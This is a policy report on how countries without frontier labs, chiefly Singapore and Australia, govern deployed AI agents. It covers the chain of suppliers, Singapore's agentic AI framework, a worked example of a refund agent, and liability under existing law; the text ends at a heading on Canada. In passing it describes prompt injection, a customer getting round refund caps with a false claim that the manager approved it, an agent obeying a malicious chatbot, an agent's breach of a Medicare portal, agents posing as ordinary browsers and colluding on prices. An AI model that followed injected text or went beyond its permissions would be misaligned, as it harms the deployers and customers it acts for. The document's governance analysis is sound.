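# How middle powers without frontier labs govern deployed AI agents

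## AI agents, the firms behind them and the countries that import them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, through tools, accounts or networks and with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and process orders. Nearly all widely used agents run on models from three American companies, and most of the rest run on Chinese models. Governments in countries such as Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea therefore have to govern software whose most important part, the model, was designed and trained by a foreign company that can also switch it off.

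### From an instruction to an action

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that use agents, lists common features rather than a strict definition: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines the term more narrowly, tying it to large language models, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT.

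To see how an AI agent differs from a chatbot, suppose the manager of a hardware shop types, "Reorder whatever will sell out this month, and keep the total under $3,000." A chatbot replies with text, perhaps a list of likely products and a draft email to the supplier. The manager still has to check the shelves, place the order and pay, and at each step has a chance to notice that the list is wrong.

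An agent turns the same sentence from the manager into a series of steps. The model first calls a tool (a connection to another program) to read the shop's stock database, then a second tool to read recent sales. It works out quantities and requests prices from the supplier's ordering system, which may itself be an agent. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) uses this situation to explain the subject to Australian businesses. If the shop has set a checkpoint, the agent then stops and requests approval. Otherwise it submits the purchase order, triggers the payment and enters the delivery date in the calendar. A log records each call.

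How much can go wrong depends on an agent's range of actions and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and the permissions on them. The shop might let its agent read sales figures but cap what it can spend. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person must approve a step, so an agent can have wide permissions but little autonomy. For some agents, the range of actions is hard to define because their main tool is a computer and browser. They click and type as an employee would, so they can reach almost anything an employee's login can.

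AI agents mostly make the same errors as earlier language model systems. They invent facts, misread requests and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email affects the model as if it were an instruction from the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. For example, an agent that misreads a shop's stock figure could order four hundred tins of paint by mistake.

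### What each party can see and change

The shop's agent depends on a chain of companies. A model developer trains the model. The largest are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A cloud host runs the model on its servers. A product builder adds the instructions, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. The deployer (here the shop) is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work or services, and the user is whoever gives the agent a task.

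| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training methods and test results, and requests that reach its own service | Training, built-in safeguards and access; it can withdraw a hosted model from everyone |
| Cloud host | Customer accounts and computing load, with access to data depending on the contract | Capacity and location; it can cut off a customer |
| Product builder | The agent's design and the activity that passes through its product | Available tools, default approvals, the detail of the logs, the stop button |
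| Deployer | Its own records and whatever logs the product offers | Permissions, spending limits and checkpoints; it can disconnect the agent |
| User | The request, the result and any display of progress | The wording of the task; approval or a halt, where the product allows it |

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the product and runs it, so it can coordinate safeguards throughout. Most builders cannot do this. HubSpot, an American maker of sales and marketing software, sells a tool called Breeze that lets businesses set up agents by filling in templates. The customer decides which actions need approval, but the platform automatically picks one of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution, because HubSpot cannot foresee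 every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Deployers have uneven control even over the parts of an agent that they should be able to manage. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 give detailed traces of what the agent did, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify customers when they hit a limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously with no documented stop option, and some business platforms only let the customer halt every agent at once. Deployers can see even less of the developers' own testing, since the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results. These counts come from public documents, and only 23% of the companies responded when the researchers asked for corrections, so some undocumented controls may exist. A large bank can perhaps negotiate for more information and control in its contract.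 IMDA advises deployers to ask for such terms, and to consider another supplier or a narrower use if the answers are poor. This is sound advice for deployers with bargaining power, but the hardware shop has very little.

When something fails, each party in the chain can therefore blame another. According to the AI Agent Index website, no single entity bears clear responsibility. If the supplier also uses an agent to handle the purchase order, a second chain is involved, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns of failures between agents that fall outside any one organisation's controls.

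### Four routes into a country

The chain reaches a country in different ways, and a regulator's options depend heavily on which one is in play.

In the simplest case, a local firm subscribes to a foreign model over the internet and builds or configures its own agent around it. This arrangement involves a contract and a local deployer whom the regulator can contact with questions. The firm still has to monitor the model, since a new version can change how a finished product behaves. At PwC Singapore, for instance, the team that built a set of report-drafting agents also monitors changes to the model, according to IMDA.

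Agents also come built into office software. Thirteen of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, which act on the customer records and workflows that a company already keeps there. On several of these platforms, an incoming email or a database change can trigger an agent that then works without human involvement. A company that uses such an agent is effectively a deployer, even if all it did was renew a software licence.

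Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese models of this kind are now good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary ones. The developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's machine or monitor it for misuse, and the person running it can remove its safeguards.

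Someone abroad can also operate an agent that acts on local systems. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). In such cases, the target is in the country but the deployer is not. The target may not know that its visitor was an agent. Six of the agents in the index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only seven publish stable identifiers that a site owner could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

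### Who counts as a middle power without a frontier lab

A middle power here is a state with substantial wealth and regulatory capacity that is neither the United States nor China. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* calls Australia a middle power. Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and the larger European states also fit the definition. An importing country is one whose firms and public bodies depend mainly on frontier models from abroad.

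South Korea fits the second description least well. In 2025 it produced eight models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a ministry count in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Four more followed in the first half of 2026. Microsoft estimates that China's best model trails the frontier by 5.3 months, South Korea's by 5.9 and Canada's by 7.8, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). On that measure South Korea looks much more like China than like Australia, which is not among the seven countries with a frontier-level model. Japan is not among the seven either, but it has its own AI companies, and a venture called Noetra, with 44 investors, is building models for robotics and industry.

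Those estimates were already going out of date when they appeared in February 2026, and a country's best model is a poor guide to what its businesses buy. Brookings, an American think tank, still rates Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones. Technology Record's *Global AI adoption surges, but gaps emerge between nations, finds Microsoft* reports that South Koreans have become one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing groups of customers and that OpenAI has opened an office in Seoul. A national model gives a government a fallback, but the country's agents can still run on foreign models.

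### How deep the dependence goes

The index is again the strongest evidence on agents themselves. Companies incorporated in the United States develop 21 of its 30 products, and Chinese companies develop five. The other four come from companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. None come from companies incorporated in Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Korea or Japan. Developers other than Chinese companies and the frontier labs mostly rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The index covers general-purpose products with a large public following or a large company behind them, so it misses specialised local agents such as those of X0PA, a recruitment-software firm whose hiring agents IMDA describes. It also stops at the end of 2025.

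Consumer chatbot traffic shows the same concentration. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works through the OECD. The method removes duplicate visitors, so a Korean who uses both a domestic chatbot and ChatGPT counts once, as a visitor to the three American services. The result therefore shows that these services reach nearly everyone who uses a chatbot, but not how much those people use other chatbots as well.

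Several countries that import American models use generative AI more widely than the United States does. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 63.4% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, as did 39.5% in Australia, 37.3% in Canada and 37.1% in South Korea, compared with 31.3% in the United States. By the second quarter South Korea had reached 40.6%, the largest percentage-point rise of any economy, while Japan stood at only 24.7%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

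These figures do not count agents. Microsoft measures people who use any generative AI product, and the web-traffic figures leave out AI inside other software, where many business agents run. Nobody seems to publish a comparable count of agents by country. The nearest substitute is a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite it with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest, and "experimenting" can include very limited use. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says, without giving a figure, that organisations are rapidly deploying agents both for internal work and for dealing with customers.

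In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. A deployer in Toronto or Sydney that depended on either model would have lost access to it, however well it managed permissions and logs.

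Researchers disagree about how much middle powers should worry about depending on foreign AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Chatham House regards foreign open models as significantly better than foreign proprietary ones for this, though still a possible source of dependence. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should import frontier systems and think harder about how they do it. Under either approach, the imports continue for now, and the agents that run on them need to be governed.

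Governments have tried four approaches. The first is voluntary guidance, which carries no penalty of its own. Singapore is the clearest example, although organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The second is to leave agents to existing law and sector regulators. Australia did this most clearly, until 2026, and Canada has taken a similar course. The third is a general AI law with duties for deployers as well as developers, as in South Korea. The fourth is Australia's plan of November 2026, which would impose duties on foreign frontier developers as a condition of entry.

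## Voluntary guidance: Singapore's framework for agents and its counterparts

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary and applies both to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. Its four parts cover the limits on an agent, the people accountable for it, technical controls, and what users need to know.

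### Limits on the agent

Before a firm runs an agent, IMDA wants it to consider how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. Errors do more harm if the agent can change data as well as read it, handles personal information, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. They are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, does a complicated task, or reads material from outside the firm, such as web pages that may contain prompt injections. For some tasks, ordinary software with fixed steps may be better.

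The firm should then limit each agent to the tools and data its task requires. Where possible, software should enforce these limits, because a model can fail to follow a written instruction. If an agent must not delete records, for example, the firm should remove its permission to delete them. The firm should also have a way to take a faulty agent offline, and should use an isolated environment for risky work such as executing code.

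Each agent should also have its own identity, much as each employee has a login. IMDA recommends an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and a central catalogue that links it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Permissions should expire after a set time or session, and nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Current login systems handle some of this badly because they are usually designed for fixed permissions and one person per account. An agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create other agents and delegate work to them.

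Dayos, a Singapore company that sells office automation, used a similar risk assessment to divide up its internal IT requests. Its agent handles about 60% of them alone, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By default, the drug company MSD restricts agents that come with software it buys to working inside that software, because the vendor may not have tested how they behave elsewhere.

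### People accountable for the agent

The deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, so IMDA advises firms to divide up supervision in advance. Senior managers choose the permitted uses. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. At PwC Singapore, a designated owner is accountable for whether the report-drafting agents are appropriate for the job, and staff must check each draft before using it.

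IMDA accepts that constant oversight is impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at selected points. These include high-stakes decisions, such as a final decision in a medical or legal matter, and irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends a check when an agent behaves unusually, for example by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.

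An approval step is of little use if the approver clicks "yes" without reading. This can happen because people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well so far, which is called automation bias. IMDA suggests short requests that make the risk clear, with a written justification for high-risk actions. It also suggests measuring how often approvers reject or change an action and how long they take to respond. Few rejections or changes, or fast responses, may mean that approvers aren't reading the requests, although a reliable agent would also give them little to reject. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

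Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to reduce how often its coding agent, CodeBuddy, requests permission. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. A developer can permanently approve a type of command within a project, but CodeBuddy can still request approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

### Testing and monitoring

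Firms should test an agent's steps as well as its final result, since an agent can reach the right answer after opening files it should not have seen. IMDA advises them to check whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, handles errors, and calls the right tools in the right order. An agent can behave differently on the same input, so each test needs many runs with small variations. The test environment should resemble the real one, but an agent with access to real tools can do damage during a test.

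Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments would leak information between departments. Using seven accounts with different access rights, testers asked increasingly indirect questions about data that an account should not see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

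After testing, the firm should release the agent gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. It should keep logs that nobody can delete and set alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. A new version of the model should trigger a fresh review.

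### Information for users

IMDA says customers should learn from the interface that they are dealing with an agent. They should also know what it can decide, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they dislike a decision. Workday, an American maker of personnel and finance software, gives users factsheets on what its agents can and cannot do. For example, its recruiting agent can review candidates against a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions.

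Employees who work with agents need training in common failures, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop after an error. They also need to stay in practice at doing the work themselves. Otherwise, if an agent becomes unavailable, nobody at the firm could remember how to carry out a critical process. This could have happened to users of the two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026.

### The May 2026 revision

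The January version had no case studies, and IMDA invited companies to comment and submit their own. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May. It incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies, added 15 case studies and was about twice as long.

| Subject | January 2026 | Added in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Factors such as sensitive data and reversibility | Reliance on another company's agent; complexity of the whole system |
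| Agent identity | A unique identity for each agent | Cryptographic verification, a central catalogue and permissions that expire |
| Human approval | Regular audits of oversight | Rejection rates and response times; refusal by default when no approver is available |
| Technical controls | Sample controls for planning, tools and connections | A preference for limits in software over written instructions |
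| Groups of agents | Cascading errors and unpredictable outcomes | Uncontrolled growth in the number of agents, conflicting goals and collusion |
| Later changes | Continued testing after release | A formal review when the model, tools or business setting changes |

Most of the additions explain how firms can do what the January text recommended in general terms. The material on groups of agents is more speculative. IMDA warns, for instance, that pricing agents at competing companies could settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models.

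One of the new case studies comes from GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. It introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. At first only its own staff could use them, on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools. In the second phase, which was just beginning in May, it planned to include other agencies and then outside contractors. After the first phase, GovTech also let developers run agents in isolated environments where some commands need no approval, to spare them constant requests.

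Google and three Singapore agencies contributed the most useful evidence of how agents fail. They tested agents that operate a computer, including one that helped citizens apply for social assistance. When testers gave it irrelevant personal details, it failed to leave them out in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated everything it had received as required. In another test, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to.

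The other case studies contain less information about safety. Companies supplied these accounts of their own systems, and several of the companies sell agents. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, reports cutting a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but neither gives an error rate. IMDA thanks Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its contributors, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

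IMDA also added its own case study on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps and that came with few security controls. A firm that uses it has no supplier to negotiate with and must add the protections itself. IMDA advises firms to keep it away from financial transactions and sensitive data, divide work among several agents with narrow roles, and test the restrictions before launch by attempting forbidden actions.

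### The framework applied to a refund agent

Suppose the hardware shop wants an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and returns the money.

The shop starts with the risks. The agent handles money and personal data, and reads messages from strangers who may try to manipulate it. Some cases may not need an agent, since ordinary software can refund an unopened item returned within 30 days. For the rest, the shop gives the agent read access to orders and a refund tool that pays only to the original card, up to the purchase price, and stops at a daily total. These caps belong in the payment software. If they were only in the agent's instructions, a customer might get past them by writing that the manager had approved a $900 refund. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does something similar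 with its payroll agent. The human resources director sets a maximum transfer before each run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority.

Next, the shop has to decide which refunds need approval, and the framework gives little help. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that can require approval, but it also describes agents that ask only about payments above a set amount. MDDI (2026) was stricter in a written reply to Parliament on 6 May, which said firms should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Taken literally, that would require a person to check every refund, which would make the agent much less useful. The shop will probably pick a threshold, perhaps $100, and add a rule for unusual cases, such as a third refund to the same customer in a month. Another shop could pick $2,000 and also claim to have followed the framework.

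Before launch, the shop runs the agent on invented requests, several times each and with different wording. Some contain false claims or hidden instructions. The tester checks that the agent looked up the order before paying and that it paid the right amount. The agent then starts with small refunds, and an alert warns the manager if the number of refunds suddenly rises. If the shop later adds another agent to protect its revenue, the two could conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks those above a certain amount.

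Customers learn from the chat window that an agent is handling their request and get the name of someone to contact if they disagree with its decision. Staff still process some refunds by hand so that they can take over if the agent fails. But if the supplier's product does not keep detailed logs, the shop cannot check whether the agent looked up each order first.

### Australia's voluntary guidance

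Australia also issued voluntary advice, at first for AI in general. Its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten guardrails for organisations. Like Singapore's framework, it called for clear accountability, risk management, testing, monitoring and human control. It also asked organisations to let people affected by an AI system challenge its decisions, share information with others in the supply chain, and keep records that let outsiders assess whether the organisation had followed the guardrails.

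In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave more specific advice in its work on systems with several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, also did so in guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI.

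### The case for guidance

One reason Singapore's government gives for starting with advice is speed. Teo admitted at the launch that the framework was not as complete as the government would have liked, but said it was "still better to have articulated some expectations than none at all", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). The government wanted to reach companies while they were still designing their agent systems.

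Guidance is also easy to revise. Six months after the launch, Teo said that the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If Parliament had put the January text into a statute, adding the May material would have required an amendment. However, a law can set a general duty and leave the details to a regulator, who can update them without returning to Parliament.

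Voluntary guidance also appeals to business. MDDI describes its approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation, and IMDA expects firms that manage the risks properly to adopt agents more confidently. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), the government also wants Singapore to be known globally as a place to test AI safety. That reputation could attract foreign AI companies, which might be warier of a country that began with penalties.

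The most important argument is that firms remain liable under ordinary law. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that broad statutes, including the Personal Data Protection Act, already cover many AI risks. In another reply, MDDI said that courts can apply existing principles of contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. If the shop's refund agent leaked customers' addresses, data protection law would apply whether or not the shop had read the framework. Where existing law falls short, the government can pass a narrow statute, as it did to stop the misuse of manipulated content showing election candidates.

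### Whether advice becomes a standard

The obvious weakness of voluntary guidance is that careless firms, which are the most likely to cause harm, can ignore it. They may eventually be held liable, but usually after someone has lost money or privacy. In May the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI promised to keep monitoring and adjusting the framework but named no trigger. In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked what would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. MDDI (2026) answered that it depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When asked again about tighter requirements, MDDI referred to that answer.

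Defenders of guidance can reply that it gains force once courts, buyers and supervisors use it as a standard. In a negligence case, a court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care, and official advice is natural evidence of what that involves. A shop that put no cap on its refund agent would have trouble explaining why it ignored a published recommendation to set limits. No reported judgment in Singapore seems to have used the framework this way, but the framework is less than a year old, so this is weak evidence against the argument.

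Buyers could act sooner by writing the framework into their contracts, and new testing services make this more practical. On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents that builds on the framework. According to Chee, the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, and whether it stayed within its permissions. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same day, the first five companies were accredited as AI testers. Customers can now ask a supplier for a report from one of these testers, but no public record shows how many do.

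MDDI has said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. It cited guidelines on AI in finance and healthcare, which were written by the authorities for those sectors. These examples show how advice could become binding rules, but not that any supervisor has enforced the agent framework.

The closest example is inside the government. The framework recommends a central catalogue that links every agent to someone responsible, and GovTech is developing a registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers who answer for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Here the state is following its own advice, which is easier than getting a reluctant company to follow it.

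The government has become more open to firmer measures since news broke of the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, CNA reported on 6 October in *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The next day, a senior minister of state told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). In November, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that would let different parties verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. AsiaOne reports that the government supports the aim but intends to build on industry standards before assessing whether Singapore needs a national registry.

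## Relying on existing law: Australia until 2026 and Canada

Singapore relies on ordinary law to deal with firms that ignore its guidance. Canada, and Australia until 2026, relied on it even more. The argument for this approach is that existing law already covers most of the harm agents can do, because it applies whatever technology a firm uses. A shop that misleads a customer breaks the same law whether the false claim came from a salesperson, a printed sign or an agent. On this view, governments should find out what existing law does not cover and write new rules only for that.

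Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, made the economic case for relying on existing law. In a draft recommendation of August 2025, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), it called on the government to complete its reviews of gaps in the law, publish them and act on them. It said any new rules should be proportionate to the risk and, where possible, technology-neutral. In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Commission accepted AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It thought AI could raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though it considered this figure highly uncertain, and feared that badly designed rules would slow adoption.

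### How the law attributes an agent's words to a firm

Suppose a customer asks the hardware shop's agent how long she would have to return a drill. The agent says 90 days, although the shop's policy is 30. She buys the drill and brings it back after 60 days, and the shop refuses a refund. The shop could argue that the agent made the mistake, but this would probably fail. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. The shop put the agent on its website to answer customers, and the law will normally treat the answers as the shop's own.

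The customer then has several possible claims. Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade, and she does not have to prove that the shop meant to mislead her or was careless. She could also argue that the 90-day promise became part of the contract, since the agent made it before she paid. A negligence claim is harder because she would have to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care over what its agent told people, and that she lost money by relying on the answer.

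Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argue in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that existing law struggles to assign responsibility for AI because the systems are complex, partly autonomous and hard to explain. This is a serious problem for the negligence claim, which depends on who failed to do what. It matters much less for the consumer claim, because nobody has to explain why the model wrote "90". The customer's bigger difficulty is that a lawyer would cost more than the drill.

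### When the agent acts as well as speaks

The shop will probably have to pay for the four hundred tins of paint that its agent ordered by mistake. Courts generally judge a contract by how each side's conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side, and the order looks like the shop's because the shop gave the agent its login to the supplier's ordering system. The shop might not have to pay if the supplier knew that the order was a mistake, perhaps because the shop usually buys four tins. But if the supplier also uses an agent to handle orders, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

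The shop may be able to recover its loss from the company that built the agent, depending on their contract and on whether the product kept logs good enough to show what went wrong. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, listed unclear accountability for AI's actions among the gaps in Australian law.

In the hardest case, the agent gets into the supplier's private files on other customers while looking for a better price. The shop has made no false statement to those customers and has no contract with them, so they would need to rely on privacy law, negligence or computer-crime law. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the provider must generally describe an eligible data breach, the information concerned and what affected people should do. Those people can use the details to decide whether to sue for a serious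 invasion of privacy, and can use court procedures to get more. Police can investigate serious cases, but offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended. The agent has no intentions that a criminal court would recognise, and the shop's manager may not have known about the access.

Agents can also act for the customer. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* describes "agentic commerce" as the use of agents to make transactions for consumers with limited human oversight. Suppose a seller hides text in a web page that leads a customer's agent to buy the most expensive drill. A court would have to decide whether manipulating the agent counts as misleading the customer, who never saw the page. Treasury (2025) promised to keep consumer law under review as agents develop, and the government began examining options on agentic commerce in July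 2026.

### The mandatory guardrails Australia dropped

In 2024 the Australian government thought existing law was not enough. That September, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. According to *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024), the law would have required testing, human oversight and a right to challenge automated decisions, all of which the voluntary standard of the same month only recommended.

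The department wanted low-risk AI to "flourish largely unimpeded", so the guardrails probably wouldn't have covered the shop's refund agent. They could have covered an agent that decided who got a job or a loan. Its deployer would then have had to test it before using it, whereas consumer or discrimination law mostly applies once someone complains.

The consultation ran for a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024, *Taking responsibility*). Two of the regulators that enforce existing law supported the proposal. The corporate regulator, ASIC (2024), acknowledged likely gaps in existing law, particularly while companies are developing AI, and favoured requirements that apply before harm occurs. The privacy regulator, OAIC, supported the content of the guardrails and said they would have to work alongside laws that hold organisations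 accountable after harm. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) wrote that they agreed with the government that the current framework was not fit for purpose.

In November 2024 a Senate committee went further in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), which recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. The committee wanted the list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models such as large language models. The law would then have covered the models inside office agents, even when the agents did routine work.

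Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister in a reshuffle in May 2025. Husic had been the proposal's main supporter in government. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, says the proposal then disappeared after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, with almost no explanation from the government.

### The National AI Plan

The Australian government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan includes no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this a major reversal.

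Ayres gave reasons that day in *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*. He said that AI was advancing daily and that a "set and forget" law might not keep Australians safe. Laws on privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer protection already applied, he said, and a catch-all law could duplicate them and make individual regulators less effective and less accountable. He told reporters that the government wanted a clear view of what each agency was responsible for (Ayres, in *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*).

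The argument about speed is weak because the guardrails were mostly general duties, such as testing a system before using it, which do not go out of date when a new model appears. The argument about duplication is better. If a bank's agent misleads borrowers, a financial regulator and a new AI regulator could each wait for the other to act, or make conflicting demands. But ASIC, the financial regulator that would have faced this overlap, supported the guardrails.

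Under the plan, each regulator looks for AI harms in its own field and reports gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, which tests models and advises the government. Ministers then make targeted changes. The government had already made one such change in August 2024, when it amended the criminal code to make clear that the offences of sharing sexual material without consent cover material made with AI. The plan also left room for small changes to consumer law. A Treasury review had found that people have the same protections for AI products as for other products, with only minor points to clarify, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

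Reporters pressed Ayres on what would make the government intervene against a harmful algorithm. He named no threshold, but said the institute and other agencies would monitor developments and that the government would "crack down hard" when required. Singapore's ministers gave a similar answer about their framework.

The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the Senate committee reported. Australian Government (2026) said a "comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" but kept existing law as the foundation. It gave the AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year, and said the institute would not be a regulator.

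The response also pointed to a privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026. If organisations covered by the Privacy Act largely automate decisions that affect people's rights or interests, their privacy policies will have to say what kinds of decisions these are and what personal information they use. A large retailer whose agent decides refund disputes may have to disclose this, but the rule will not require it to tell a customer why the agent turned her down. The government is still considering a right to request meaningful information about how an automated decision was made.

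### The Office of AI and the Australian Standards

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a more centralised approach on 15 July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said the government's response had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He set up an Office of AI in his own department and promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in Parliament early in 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes this as a shift away from the December plan, which had favoured voluntary guidance and targeted amendments.

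The shift was small for firms that use agents. *AI in Australia's interests*, a release from Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, concentrates on large data centres and AI training. Data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies and use water efficiently, and companies could not train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Baker McKenzie expects the standards to guide responsible use of AI as well, but their scope was still undecided. Albanese said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because that could drive investment away.

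Five days later, ministers published a list of consumer safety priorities that is more relevant to agents (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*). It includes a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm in advance. It also includes privacy reform, workplace safety, the options on agentic commerce, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Fraser welcomed the duty of care because it could apply in many situations, but pointed out that most of the list was old. The government had promised the duty of care in late 2024, and a royal commission had recommended the framework for automated decisions in July 2023.

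In August, Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI and whether existing law is adequate. Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

### Canada's failed bill

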